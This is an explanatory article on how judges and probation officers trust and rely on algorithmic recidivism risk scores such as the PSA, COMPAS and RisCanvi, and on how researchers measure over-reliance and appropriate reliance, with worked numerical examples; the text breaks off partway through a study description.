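# Trust in AI advice and reliance on it in recidivism prediction and other high-stakes decisions

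## Risk scores as advice to judges and probation officers

When police in the United States arrest someone and book them into jail, a judge soon has to decide whether to release or detain that person until trial. The judge sees the charge, the criminal record and, in many courts, a risk score that estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The judge may follow the score, disregard it or weigh it with the other information.

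A risk assessment instrument turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event. Parole boards consult these scores when deciding on early release, prison staff when deciding on temporary leave, and probation officers when deciding how closely to supervise a convicted person in the community. In each case the score is advice, because a person sees it and makes the final decision. Many experiments test whether people trust such advice and whether it changes their decisions. To interpret these experiments, readers need to know what the score measures, which varies a good deal between instruments.

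### From case file to score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) informs the bail decision just described. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a US philanthropy, developed it in 2013 from about 750,000 cases, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) now helps courts adopt it. It uses nine factors, listed in APPR's *How the PSA Works*: age at arrest, a current violent charge, another pending charge, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and an earlier sentence to incarceration. All come from official adult records. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) forbids staff to use anything the person says in an interview.

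Each factor adds points, and software converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. The advice to the judge comes from a separate Release Conditions Matrix, a policy table that each local court system writes to pair scores with conditions of release. Two counties can therefore attach different advice to the same score. APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) recommends that the matrix never include detention, so a judge who detains someone because of a high score has gone beyond what the table is supposed to advise.

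COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is sold by the company equivant, formerly Northpointe. It began in 1998 as an aid to planning rehabilitation, such as a probation officer's choice of programme for someone, and courts later began using it in sentencing. It has separate scales for misconduct before trial, general recidivism (any new offence) and violent recidivism. The violent scale is a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and problems with education and work. The think tank R Street Institute (2023) listed categories of inputs to COMPAS, such as criminal history, substance use, family and living situation, but the company treats the specifics as proprietary. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the scores come with warnings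 about the tool's limits.

RisCanvi, used in Catalonia's prisons since 2009, relies far more on staff judgement. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that professionals interview each prisoner every six months, enter their findings as risk factors, and receive a risk level. A short version has 10 items. The complete version has 43 and is used for violent offenders and anyone who scores as high risk on the short version. Both cover five outcomes: general recidivism, violent recidivism, self-harm, violence inside the prison, and breaking the terms of leave. The risk levels inform decisions on parole, leave and transfers between prisons.

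The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an external audit of RisCanvi by a data firm, describes the short scale for violence inside the prison. A prisoner serving a sentence, rather than awaiting trial, starts at −3. A history of violence, earlier misconduct in prison, and a drug or alcohol problem each add 3, and a lack of money adds 2. A convicted man with a history of violence and no money scores −3 + 3 + 2 = 2. The cut-off for "high" is 5, so the program labels him low risk. If he also had a drug problem, he would reach the cut-off. Experts chose these weights in 2010. Since a later revision, RisCanvi has used logistic regression for general recidivism. This statistical method estimates the weights from past cases and turns the sum into a probability. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025),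 the Catalan government planned to update the algorithm during 2025.

None of the three resembles a language model, and they reach the decision-maker by different routes. An American bail judge sees the PSA result directly. According to Euronews (2024), a Spanish judge who rules on parole typically receives a report on where the prisoner is housed and how he has behaved. The RisCanvi level reaches the judge mainly through the evaluations that prison staff write, and it already depends on the judgement of the people who filled in the factors.

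### How good the advice is

The usual measure of such an instrument is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.68 means this happens about 68 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

Most instruments score near that figure. For the PSA, APPR reports values between 0.55 and 0.68, depending on the scale and the place; the lowest was for missed court dates in Harris County, Texas. APPR calls 0.55 "fair", although such a ranking beats chance by only five cases in a hundred. Dribia found 0.65 for general recidivism and 0.68 for violent recidivism on RisCanvi's complete scale, and gives 0.7 for COMPAS as a comparison. *Psychometric prediction of penitentiary recidivism* summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues, which found a median of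 0.72 for violent crime and 0.66 for general recidivism.

The AUC measures how well an instrument ranks people by risk, but the rating a judge or prison psychologist sees also depends on where someone sets the cutoff for "high risk". In the audit of RisCanvi, two scales with almost the same AUC gave very different ratings for general recidivism. The short scale (AUC 0.68) rated 60% of those who reoffended as high risk, and 31% of those who did not. The complete scale rated only 19% of those who reoffended as high risk, and 6% of those who did not. A psychologist who accepts every rating from the complete scale will seldom hold back someone who would not reoffend, but will miss four in five of those who would.

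Low base rates can also make a risk flag easy to misread. In the cases researchers used to build the PSA, 4 to 11% of people with a violence flag were arrested for a new violent offence before trial, against 1 to 3% of people without the flag. The flag is informative, since the flagged group had a clearly higher rate. But at least 89 of every 100 flagged people had no such arrest, and a judge who sees only the word "violence" on a sheet may well overestimate the risk.

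### What the score predicts

Developers train and test risk instruments on recorded events rather than on crime itself, and the events differ between instruments. The PSA counts any arrest during pretrial release, even one by summons. California's parole instrument predicts a felony arrest within three years of release, according to the regulation reproduced in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). RisCanvi's label for recidivism is a return to prison under a new sentence within five years.

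Re-arrest is a poor stand-in for reoffending because many offences never lead to an arrest, and some people are arrested without having committed an offence. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, add that arrest rates often differ across demographic groups. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are arrested more often for the same conduct. The instrument then learns to score them higher, and the higher scores seem to justify the patrols.

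Re-imprisonment rests on a court's finding, which removes part of that problem, but courts are slow. Singh and Castillo point out that a person may finish a sentence and then return to prison for a crime committed before it began, which a simple count of returns would wrongly record as a new offence. They worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal rules into a labelling procedure, refining it until it agreed with the researchers' own labels. The Catalan data that Dribia used have separate measures for a return to prison, a return to prison or to a sentence served in the community, and any new court case. An instrument can look better or worse depending on which definition the auditor picks.

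If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court, and no labelling can supply that information. People can see that "high risk" advice was wrong only when a judge has rejected it and released the person.

### The dispute over lay predictions

For a few years, the main argument about these tools was whether they predicted any better than untrained people. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were as accurate as COMPAS, which was right in about 65% of cases according to Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*. Dressel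 and Farid also built a predictor that used only age and the number of previous convictions. It was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had 137 features by their count.

Bansak (2019), in *Can non-experts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, questioned the finding soon afterwards, and Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment. They got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms beat the humans on three other sets of cases. Participants in the original experiment were told after each answer whether they had been right, and the algorithms' lead was widest without this feedback. The lead was also wider when the descriptions contained more risk factors, which the algorithms used better than people did. Judges learn the outcome late or never and have thick files, so their situation is closer to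 the conditions that favour the algorithms.

The original study's point about simplicity still holds. Singh and Castillo trained new models on records of prisoners released in Catalonia and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. A short scoring system with whole-number weights did as well as a much more complex machine-learning model. Both reached about 70% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. The current version of RisCanvi reached 55%. In this test, better data improved accuracy far more than added complexity did.

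Their search produced 78 models of about equal quality. Two models drawn at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, but for roughly three people in ten, at least one model disagreed with the rest. These people were mostly near the cut-off, and the advice about them depends on which of the equally defensible models the prison service installs.

The comparison of lay people with COMPAS also left out how these tools are used in practice, where a judge sees the score and then makes the decision herself. She may be more accurate than both an unaided human and the algorithm, or less accurate than either, depending on when she lets the score change her mind.

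### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

The standard terms come from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on people who work with automated systems. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it, because workload, confidence in one's own skill and workplace rules also affect it. A tired clerk, for example, may rely on a tool she thinks is mediocre.

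Trust is an attitude that researchers cannot observe directly, so they use questionnaires to ask people how willing they are to depend on a system. What people report is their stated trust. Satisfaction is how content people say they are with the system or its explanations, and it can differ from trust. A probation officer may find a score sheet clear and pleasant to use but think the score is worthless, or she may resent a clumsy program but believe its predictions.

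Reliance means letting the advice determine or shift one's decision. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, if a defendant would come to every hearing, a judge over-relies when a high score persuades her to detain him after she had meant to release him. She under-relies if she detains him despite a low score.

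Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information. It can produce errors of commission, as when a judge follows a high score even though the file gives good reason to discount the old convictions behind it. It can also produce errors of omission, as when a low score leads her to overlook a report that the defendant has threatened a witness. Over-reliance is relying too much on the advice in a particular case, and automation bias is one of several possible causes.

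All of these terms depend on calling advice "right" or "wrong", which is hard to do with a probability. If an instrument gives a man a 10% chance of a violent arrest and police then arrest him for assault, the estimate may still have been sound, because one in ten such people is arrested for violence. Experimenters deal with this by using old cases with known outcomes, and by either turning the score into a yes-or-no prediction or scoring estimates over many cases. They also differ in what they ask people to predict, so advice that is wrong in one experiment may not be wrong in another. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that recidivism prediction was the most common task in the legal studies they surveyed. Some studies used re-arrest within two years as the outcome, some used only violent re-arrest, and some had people estimate a likelihood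 in steps of ten percentage points.

### Four judges

Suppose that four judges have each detained a defendant with a high score. The court's records look the same for all of them.

Judge Alvarez read the file and decided to detain the defendant before she looked at the risk score, which was high. She agreed with the score but did not rely on it, since she would have made the same decision without it. Her decision doesn't show whether she trusts the instrument. If the score was wrong, she made the same error independently, and calling that over-reliance would attribute to the instrument an error it did not cause. The score may have made her more confident, which could matter later, for instance if the defence asks her to reconsider, but it did not change this decision.

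Judge Brandt thinks the instrument is poor and would have released the man, but she detains him because she fears being blamed. If she releases him despite a high score and he hurts someone, a newspaper can report that she was warned. If she detains a man who would have come to court, nobody will ever know. She relies on the score completely without trusting it. Whether she over-relies on it depends on whether the score was wrong. On a questionnaire, she would count as a sceptic, like the many people who work with RisCanvi and do not trust it, according to an audit quoted by Euronews. Automation bias doesn't describe her behaviour well, because she gives the score no special credit. A clearer explanation of the score would probably not change her decision, but protection from blame might.

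Judge Cole reports high trust in the instrument. She writes down her own view before she looks at the score, and the two have matched in every case so far, so her decisions show no reliance on it, let alone over-reliance. Training that raised her trust further would not have changed any of those decisions. Her questionnaire answers are only weak evidence of what she will do when a score contradicts her. If she read the score first, neither she nor anyone else could tell whether her view was her own.

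Suppose Judge Dunn sees a high risk score and detains the defendant without opening the file, and the score happens to be right. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, so her decision would count as appropriate reliance. Skipping the file suggests that she trusts the score, but she might also skip it because she has forty hearings before lunch. If the advice is right 65 times in 100, as with COMPAS, a judge who always follows it without checking will show 65 cases of appropriate reliance and 35 of over-reliance, despite doing the same thing every time. A stricter definition of appropriate reliance would require her to have a reason to accept each particular score. Experimenters mostly classify reliance by the result, because they can count results, but a single correct result doesn't distinguish Judge Dunn from a colleague who spent an hour with the file.

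## How stated trust and reliance are measured

A judge may agree with a risk score without having used it, or follow a score she does not believe. To distinguish these cases, researchers need the judge's answers to a trust questionnaire and her decisions both before and after she saw the score. Both kinds of data are hard to interpret, because people can give the same questionnaire answers for different reasons, and researchers have several formulas for over-reliance that produce very different figures from the same behaviour.

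### Trust questionnaires

Researchers most often measure trust in AI with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Their Trust between People and Automation scale has 12 statements, and people rate how far they agree with each. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) used it after an experiment with an automated decision aid. Seven statements are favourable, such as "The automated decision aid is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the automated decision aid".

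Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the five unfavourable ratings and average all 12 into one trust score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this practice with 1,485 people, who observed and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The single score fitted the answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when the analysis treated trust and distrust as two separate attitudes.

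Suppose a probation officer thinks a risk score predicts well but suspects that the county bought it to cut staff. On a scale from 1 to 7, she gives 6 to all seven favourable statements and 6 to all five unfavourable ones. Her unfavourable ratings count as 2 after reversal, so her average is 4.3. A colleague with no opinion, who marks 4 throughout, averages 4.0. Their scores are close even though the officer has strong views in both directions. If a study finds that trust hardly predicts decisions, this averaging may be part of the reason.

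The Human-Computer Trust scale, which Madsen and Gregor published in 2000, has separate parts for a system's reliability, its technical competence, how well the user understands it, faith in it and personal attachment to it. An explanation of a risk score might raise only the ratings for understanding. The total trust rating would then rise even if nobody had become more willing to act on the risk score.

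Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2018) is separate from Lee and See's review of the same name. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used an adapted version with ten statements, rated from 1 to 5, on familiarity, predictability, the general propensity to trust, and confidence in automation. The statement "I usually tend to trust automated systems" describes the person more than the system. People who received no explanation cannot sensibly rate another statement, "I feel confident in relying on the model's outputs after receiving explanations", so it can't show whether explanations raise trust.

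Such rewording is common. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the original questionnaires, and add that researchers rarely check whether the altered version still measures the same thing. Some changes go well beyond replacing "system" with "AI". *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a version for a simulated combat task that includes the statement "I can trust that blue lights indicate soldiers". A high rating on that statement is close to a belief that the aid is accurate, and a person could believe that without being willing to depend on it.

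Researchers can also ask a single question, such as how much a person trusts the aid overall. It takes seconds to answer, so they can ask it after every case and see whether trust falls when the advice is plainly wrong. But a single rating can't measure trust and distrust separately, and a careless answer affects it more than it would affect an average of 12 answers. A long questionnaire at the end of the session gives a more stable measure, but it records only one overall impression of all the cases, and the last few may influence that impression most.

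When trust is measured also affects how a correlation can be interpreted. Judge Cole, for instance, may trust the instrument because it has always matched her own view. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between self-reported reliance and following advice, which therefore can't establish which came first.

Measures of satisfaction are less settled. The studies that Lai and colleagues surveyed asked about helpfulness, ease of use, frustration and much else. Many did not publish their questions, so readers cannot check whether those studies' "satisfaction" items differ from items that another team labeled "trust".

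### Decisions before and after the advice

In a one-step procedure, participants see the score from the start, and the researcher records only their final decisions. The researcher can then calculate the agreement rate, which is the share of final decisions that match the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this rate does not distinguish explicit reliance from cases where a person's own judgement happened to match the advice.

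A two-step procedure shows whether people change their answers after seeing a system's advice. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), participants answered multiple-choice logic questions alone, then saw the system's answer and could change theirs.

In the following example, people judge 100 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. They record a first judgement, see the advice and decide again. The advice is right in 70 cases and wrong in 30. For simplicity, nobody in this example changes a first judgement that already agrees with the advice.

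| | Advice right | Advice wrong | All cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| First judgement equals the advice | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| First judgement differs | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Person switches to the advice | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Person keeps the first judgement | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Final decision equals the advice | 64 | 21 | 85 |

The match rate is the share of first judgements that equal the advice, here 70%. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the advised answer. There are 30 disagreements and 15 switches, so it is 50%. The agreement rate is 85%, and it combines the other two:

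agreement rate = match rate + switch rate × (1 − match rate) = 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.85

A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the advice influenced people's decisions. If people's first judgements matched the advice in 90 of 100 cases and they never changed their minds, their agreement rate would be 90%, higher than in the example, even though they did not rely on the advice at all.

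The same table also gives accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, a person who disagrees with wrong advice must be right. The first judgements are therefore right in 70 cases: 55 where people agree with right advice and 15 where they disagree with wrong advice. The final decisions are right in 73 cases, 64 where people agree with right advice and 9 where they still disagree with wrong advice. The three-point gain in accuracy doesn't show that the advice corrected nine errors and caused six.

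### Errors people would have made anyway

The most direct measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people end up accepting. In the example, they accept it in 21 of 30 cases, so raw over-reliance is 70%. This figure includes any cases in which people would have made the same error without the advice.

In 15 of those 21 cases, however, they had made the same error before seeing the advice. Someone who ignored the advice and submitted those first judgements would still have a raw over-reliance of 15 in 30, or 50%. The advice could mislead people only in the other 15 cases, where they had started with the right answer, and they switched to the wrong one in six of these. Over-reliance caused by the advice is therefore 6 in 15, or 40%.

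Harder cases also raise the raw over-reliance figure, even when people defer no more to the instrument. If two groups respond to disagreement with the instrument in the same way, but one gets more cases that both people and the instrument tend to get wrong, that group will show more raw over-reliance. A court that responded by training its staff to distrust the score would not fix the cause, which is harder cases.

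Even the 40% is an estimate, because some people change their answers whenever they get a second look. In the 15 cases where the advice repeated a person's own error, it may also have done harm by keeping that person from rechecking the file and correcting the error. Comparing first and final answers can't reveal this.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance differently, as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by the number of initial disagreements. In the example, that is 6 in 30, or 20%. The same 100 cases thus give an over-reliance of 70%, 40% or 20%, depending on the formula, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which denominator each one used.

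### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that exclude cases where the person's initial judgment matched the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), a study in which people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive, reproduces the definitions.

Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person ends up with the right answer:

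relative AI reliance = 9 / (9 + 6) = 60%

Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer:

relative self-reliance = 9 / (9 + 6) = 60%

A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both. A judge who always switches to the score's prediction has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%, and one who never switches has the reverse. A judge who tosses a coin at every disagreement to decide whether to switch will score about 50% on each. The two ratios add up to 100% for anyone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. In the example they add up to 120%, because people switched in 60% of the disagreements where the advice was right and in 40% of those where it was wrong. This means they could tell good advice from bad, but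 not very well.

Reading relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together helps avoid the common mistake of treating a greater readiness to follow advice as better use of it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed the important features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Much of the gain in relative AI reliance may therefore have come from a greater readiness to follow the advice.

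A drawback of the ratios is that they ignore 70 of the 100 cases, leaving 15 for each ratio. If a judge worked through 20 cases at these rates, each ratio would be based on three, and one change of mind would move it by 33 percentage points. Researchers therefore pool decisions from many people, which hides the difference between a group whose members all follow the advice some of the time and a group in which some people usually follow it and others rarely do.

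Raees and Papangelis describe a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that discards no cases. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, and the scheme labels all eight combinations. One is the odd case of a person who starts with the right answer, receives advice that confirms it and then changes to the wrong one. The example assumes that such cases don't occur, but a real dataset may contain them.

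### How often people follow advice, and how well they choose

All of these measures classify advice as right or wrong by the outcome. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this leads to contradictions. Many studies find that people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow it too rarely. But when researchers count the errors, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people follow it too often.

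Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person's final decision follows the AI when the AI and the person's own judgement differ. In the example, this is the switch rate, 50%. They compare it with the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose after seeing the case, her own first judgement and the advice. She knows how often her judgement and the advice tend to be right in cases of that kind, but she doesn't know the outcome.

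To apply this to the 100 cases, suppose the defendant has recent convictions in 18 of the 30 disagreements and only old convictions in the other 12. The advice is right in 12 of the 18 cases with recent convictions, but in only 3 of the 12 with old ones.

1. Always following the advice gives 70% accuracy, and so does always keeping the first judgement. Guo and colleagues call the better of these two figures the rational baseline, here 70%.
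2. The rational decision-maker follows the advice in the 18 cases with recent convictions and keeps her own answer in the 12 with old ones. She is right in 12 + 9 = 21 of the disagreements. With the 55 cases where she and the advice were both right from the start, that makes 76%, the rational benchmark.
3. The most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources is therefore 6 percentage points. The people in the example reached 73% and gained 3.
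4. They followed the advice in 15 disagreements, and the rational decision-maker followed it in 18. If she were limited to 15, she would spend them all on cases with recent convictions and could expect 75%.
5. Following the advice too seldom thus cost 76 − 75 = 1 point, a sixth of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues call this the reliance loss. Following it in the wrong cases cost 75 − 73 = 2 points, a third of the possible gain, which they call the discrimination loss.

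By this definition, people in the example under-rely on the advice, although their raw over-reliance was 70%. The definition also changes the practical lesson, because teaching people that the instrument's advice is poor when the convictions are old could recover two points, while a campaign to raise or lower trust in the instrument could recover at most one.

The framework can also give different errors different weights. In an accuracy score, a needless detention and a new violent offence each count as one error, though few judges would consider them equally serious.

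The method's weak point is its benchmark. Almost every real case file is unique, so nobody knows how often the advice is right for exactly that kind of file. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by assuming the rational decision-maker could have known each case's recorded outcome, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases. In the example, using the upper bound raises the benchmark from 76% to 85%, eliminates the reliance loss and increases the discrimination loss from a third of the possible gain to four-fifths. Their main results use the upper bound, which tends to favour the finding that people choose badly among cases, but they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

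Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with AI advice, and suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the advice more often than the rational decision-maker would, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the advice on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their judgements. Such an experiment can hardly show how well people combine advice with their own knowledge, because they have too little useful knowledge to add.

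### Weight of advice

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted re-arrest by giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. They did not follow any fixed rule in converting one to the other. Advice can therefore change someone's estimate without changing their decision, and researchers who record only the decision will miss that change.

For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

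weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a probation officer puts the chance of re-arrest at 30%, sees an instrument's estimate of 50% and settles on 35%. The weight of advice is (35 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way toward the instrument's estimate. If her cut-off for close supervision is 40%, her decision stays the same and her switch rate is zero. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis inverts the fraction, which would give 4 here.

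The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. An officer who starts at 48%, sees advice of 50% and ends at 53% has a weight of 2.5, although she moved only five points. Someone who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 may come from a group in which everyone moved halfway to the advice or from one in which half adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. The formula also doesn't account for the actual outcome, so a high weight may reflect either good judgment or over-reliance.

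### Current practice

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies published since 2018 and kept 22 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They excluded studies that recorded only agreement, switching or accuracy, so the 22 represent the more careful part of the field. Sixteen reported accuracy, thirteen reported over-reliance in some form, and eight reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Eight reported the agreement rate, and eight the switch rate. Twenty used a procedure with at least two steps.

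Even in this group, the review lists only nine studies that also measured stated trust and two that measured satisfaction. Twenty of the group's studies used lay participants, seven simulated the AI, and one concerned recidivism. These studies therefore provide very little direct evidence on whether judges' trust in a risk score matches their use of it.

The formulas are even harder to apply to language models, because they assume a single piece of advice, a single answer and a known truth. A probation officer who drafts a report with a language model may go back and forth with it ten times, keeping the model's argument but dropping its recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether such a person relied on the model at all. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text survives in the final version, tracking its influence from turn to turn, and recording whether people check its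 claims. None of these measures is comparable with a switch rate, so results from risk scores can't be assumed to apply to language models, even if both studies use the word "reliance".

### A study that could measure the gap

To test whether an explanation beside a risk score raises trust without changing decisions, researchers could randomly assign probation officers to see no advice, the score alone, or the score with an explanation. Random assignment matters because officers who choose to read explanations may already differ from those who don't, for instance by being more sceptical.

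All three groups record a first judgement and then decide again. The group without advice only rereads the file before its second decision. If its members abandon a correct first answer in 1 of 15 comparable cases, the score caused about 5 of the 6 harmful changes in the worked example, and the other would have happened without it. Because recording a first judgement may change how people use advice, the researchers could also show some officers the score from the start.

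Studies of reliance need enough cases in which the advice is wrong. In a study by He and colleagues, the system gave correct advice on four questions in each batch of six and misleading advice on the other two. Recidivism researchers can select real cases in which the instrument was wrong instead of inventing false scores. But if the score is wrong far more often in the study than in practice, officers may notice and trust it less than they would at work.

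Each officer should answer the trust questionnaire before and after the cases, with trust and distrust reported separately, so that the researchers can compare the change in her trust with her switch rate. They should then ask her in how many cases the risk score changed her decision. If she switched in six cases but remembers only two, the score influenced her more than she noticed. Neither the questionnaire nor the switch rate alone would show this.

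The analysis needs care because part of the hypothesis is that something stays the same. A conventional test measures how surprising the data would be if the groups did not differ. If the data would not be surprising, the result is "not significant", which may mean that the groups behave alike or that the study was too small to detect a difference.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) twice treats a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. Participants rejected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them. The difference was not significant, and the paper calls the two rates comparable. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.20. If the rate without explanations is 40%, that interval is compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 32% to 44% with them. A drop of eight percentage points in how often people reject wrong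 advice would matter to a court. The paper also infers from a p-value of 0.387 that the effect of explanations on following advice "does not differ" between right and wrong advice, but a p-value that high doesn't establish that the effects are the same.

An equivalence test presumes that a difference is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, the researchers state the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, such as five percentage points in the switch rate. They then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 points, which would rule out a larger difference in either direction. The result on rejecting wrong advice would fail this check because its 90% interval extends to about seven points below the starting rate.

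Passing the equivalence test takes a large study. If the true switching rate is 50% in both groups, researchers need about 1,700 disagreements per group for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of five percentage points. If 30 cases in 100 produce a disagreement, as in the worked example, that means about 5,700 cases per group, or 285 officers judging 20 cases each. The number needed is higher in practice because decisions by the same officer resemble one another. The studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis had an average of 309 participants each, counting all groups. To claim that trust rose while decisions stayed the same, researchers need to find a clear difference in trust and pass an equivalence test for switching.

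### Outcomes missing for detained people

Most of these measures need the outcome of each case, which detention hides. The missing outcomes can change a rate of over-reliance considerably.

Court records don't show whether detained defendants would have been arrested again if released, so they can't establish a judge's raw over-reliance, the share of wrong flags she accepts. Suppose an instrument flags 100 defendants as high risk. The judge detains 80 and releases 20, and police later arrest 5 of the 20. The flag was wrong for the other 15. The rearrest rate among those released is a poor guide to the rate for the detained, because the judge presumably released the defendants who seemed safest. If a quarter of the detained would have been arrested again, she accepted 60 wrong flags and rejected 15, so her raw over-reliance is 60 in 75, or 80%. If three-quarters would have been arrested again,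 she accepted 20 wrong flags and rejected 15, so the figure is 20 in 35, or 57%.

When a judge releases someone with a low risk score and police arrest him again, court data show the error. The data don't show the error when a judge trusts a high score and jails someone who would not have been arrested again.

Experimenters use old cases whose outcomes are known. In a study that Guo and colleagues outline, 200 participants judge 20 defendants each, and all 4,000 observations include whether the defendant was re-arrested. But such a sample leaves out the defendants whom judges detained, so it measures over-reliance only for defendants whom a judge had already thought safe enough to release. Prisoners who serve a full sentence are eventually released, which helps in testing parole instruments, but their later conduct doesn't show what they would have done if a board had released them two years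 earlier.

Researchers can calculate the switch rate and the weight of advice without outcome data. A court could ask its judges to record a provisional decision before they open the score, then count how often they change it. This would show how much the judges rely on the instrument and whether scores move them more often towards detention or release. To learn how many of those changes were mistakes, the court would need further assumptions about how the people it detained would have behaved if released.

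## Experiments that recorded both trust and decisions

To show that an explanation raises trust without changing decisions, an experiment must record both. One large experiment on recidivism prediction asked people whether they found the advice useful, which is not the same as trusting it. The closest evidence on trust comes from related tasks, such as choosing where to send a police patrol, deciding which students need support and estimating jail sentences.

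### Recidivism predictions that people could experiment with

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people make better use of a prediction when they can change the facts and see how the prediction changes. The advice came from a simple statistical model that the researchers trained on seven facts about each defendant, such as age, race and criminal record. For defendants in a US Department of Justice dataset, the model predicted whether they would be arrested again or miss a court date before trial. For those in a public dataset of COMPAS cases, it predicted whether they would commit a new offence within two years.

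For each dataset, 1,296 people were recruited through Mechanical Turk and split at random into six groups of 216. Everyone practised on a few examples and then judged 20 defendants in the test. One group had no help, and the others had help either during practice only or during both practice and the test. Static help showed the model's prediction and coloured each fact about the defendant to show which way it pushed the result. Interactive help added sliders and menus for editing the defendant's profile, so a participant could change the age from 30 to 50 and see whether the model still predicted a violation.

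In both datasets, participants who had the interactive version throughout were significantly more likely to call the help useful than those who had static help throughout. Their decisions were no more accurate, even though the interactive groups spent about 12 minutes on the task and the others about 7. Their over-reliance did not drop significantly either, and in the Justice Department data they accepted more wrong predictions than any other group.

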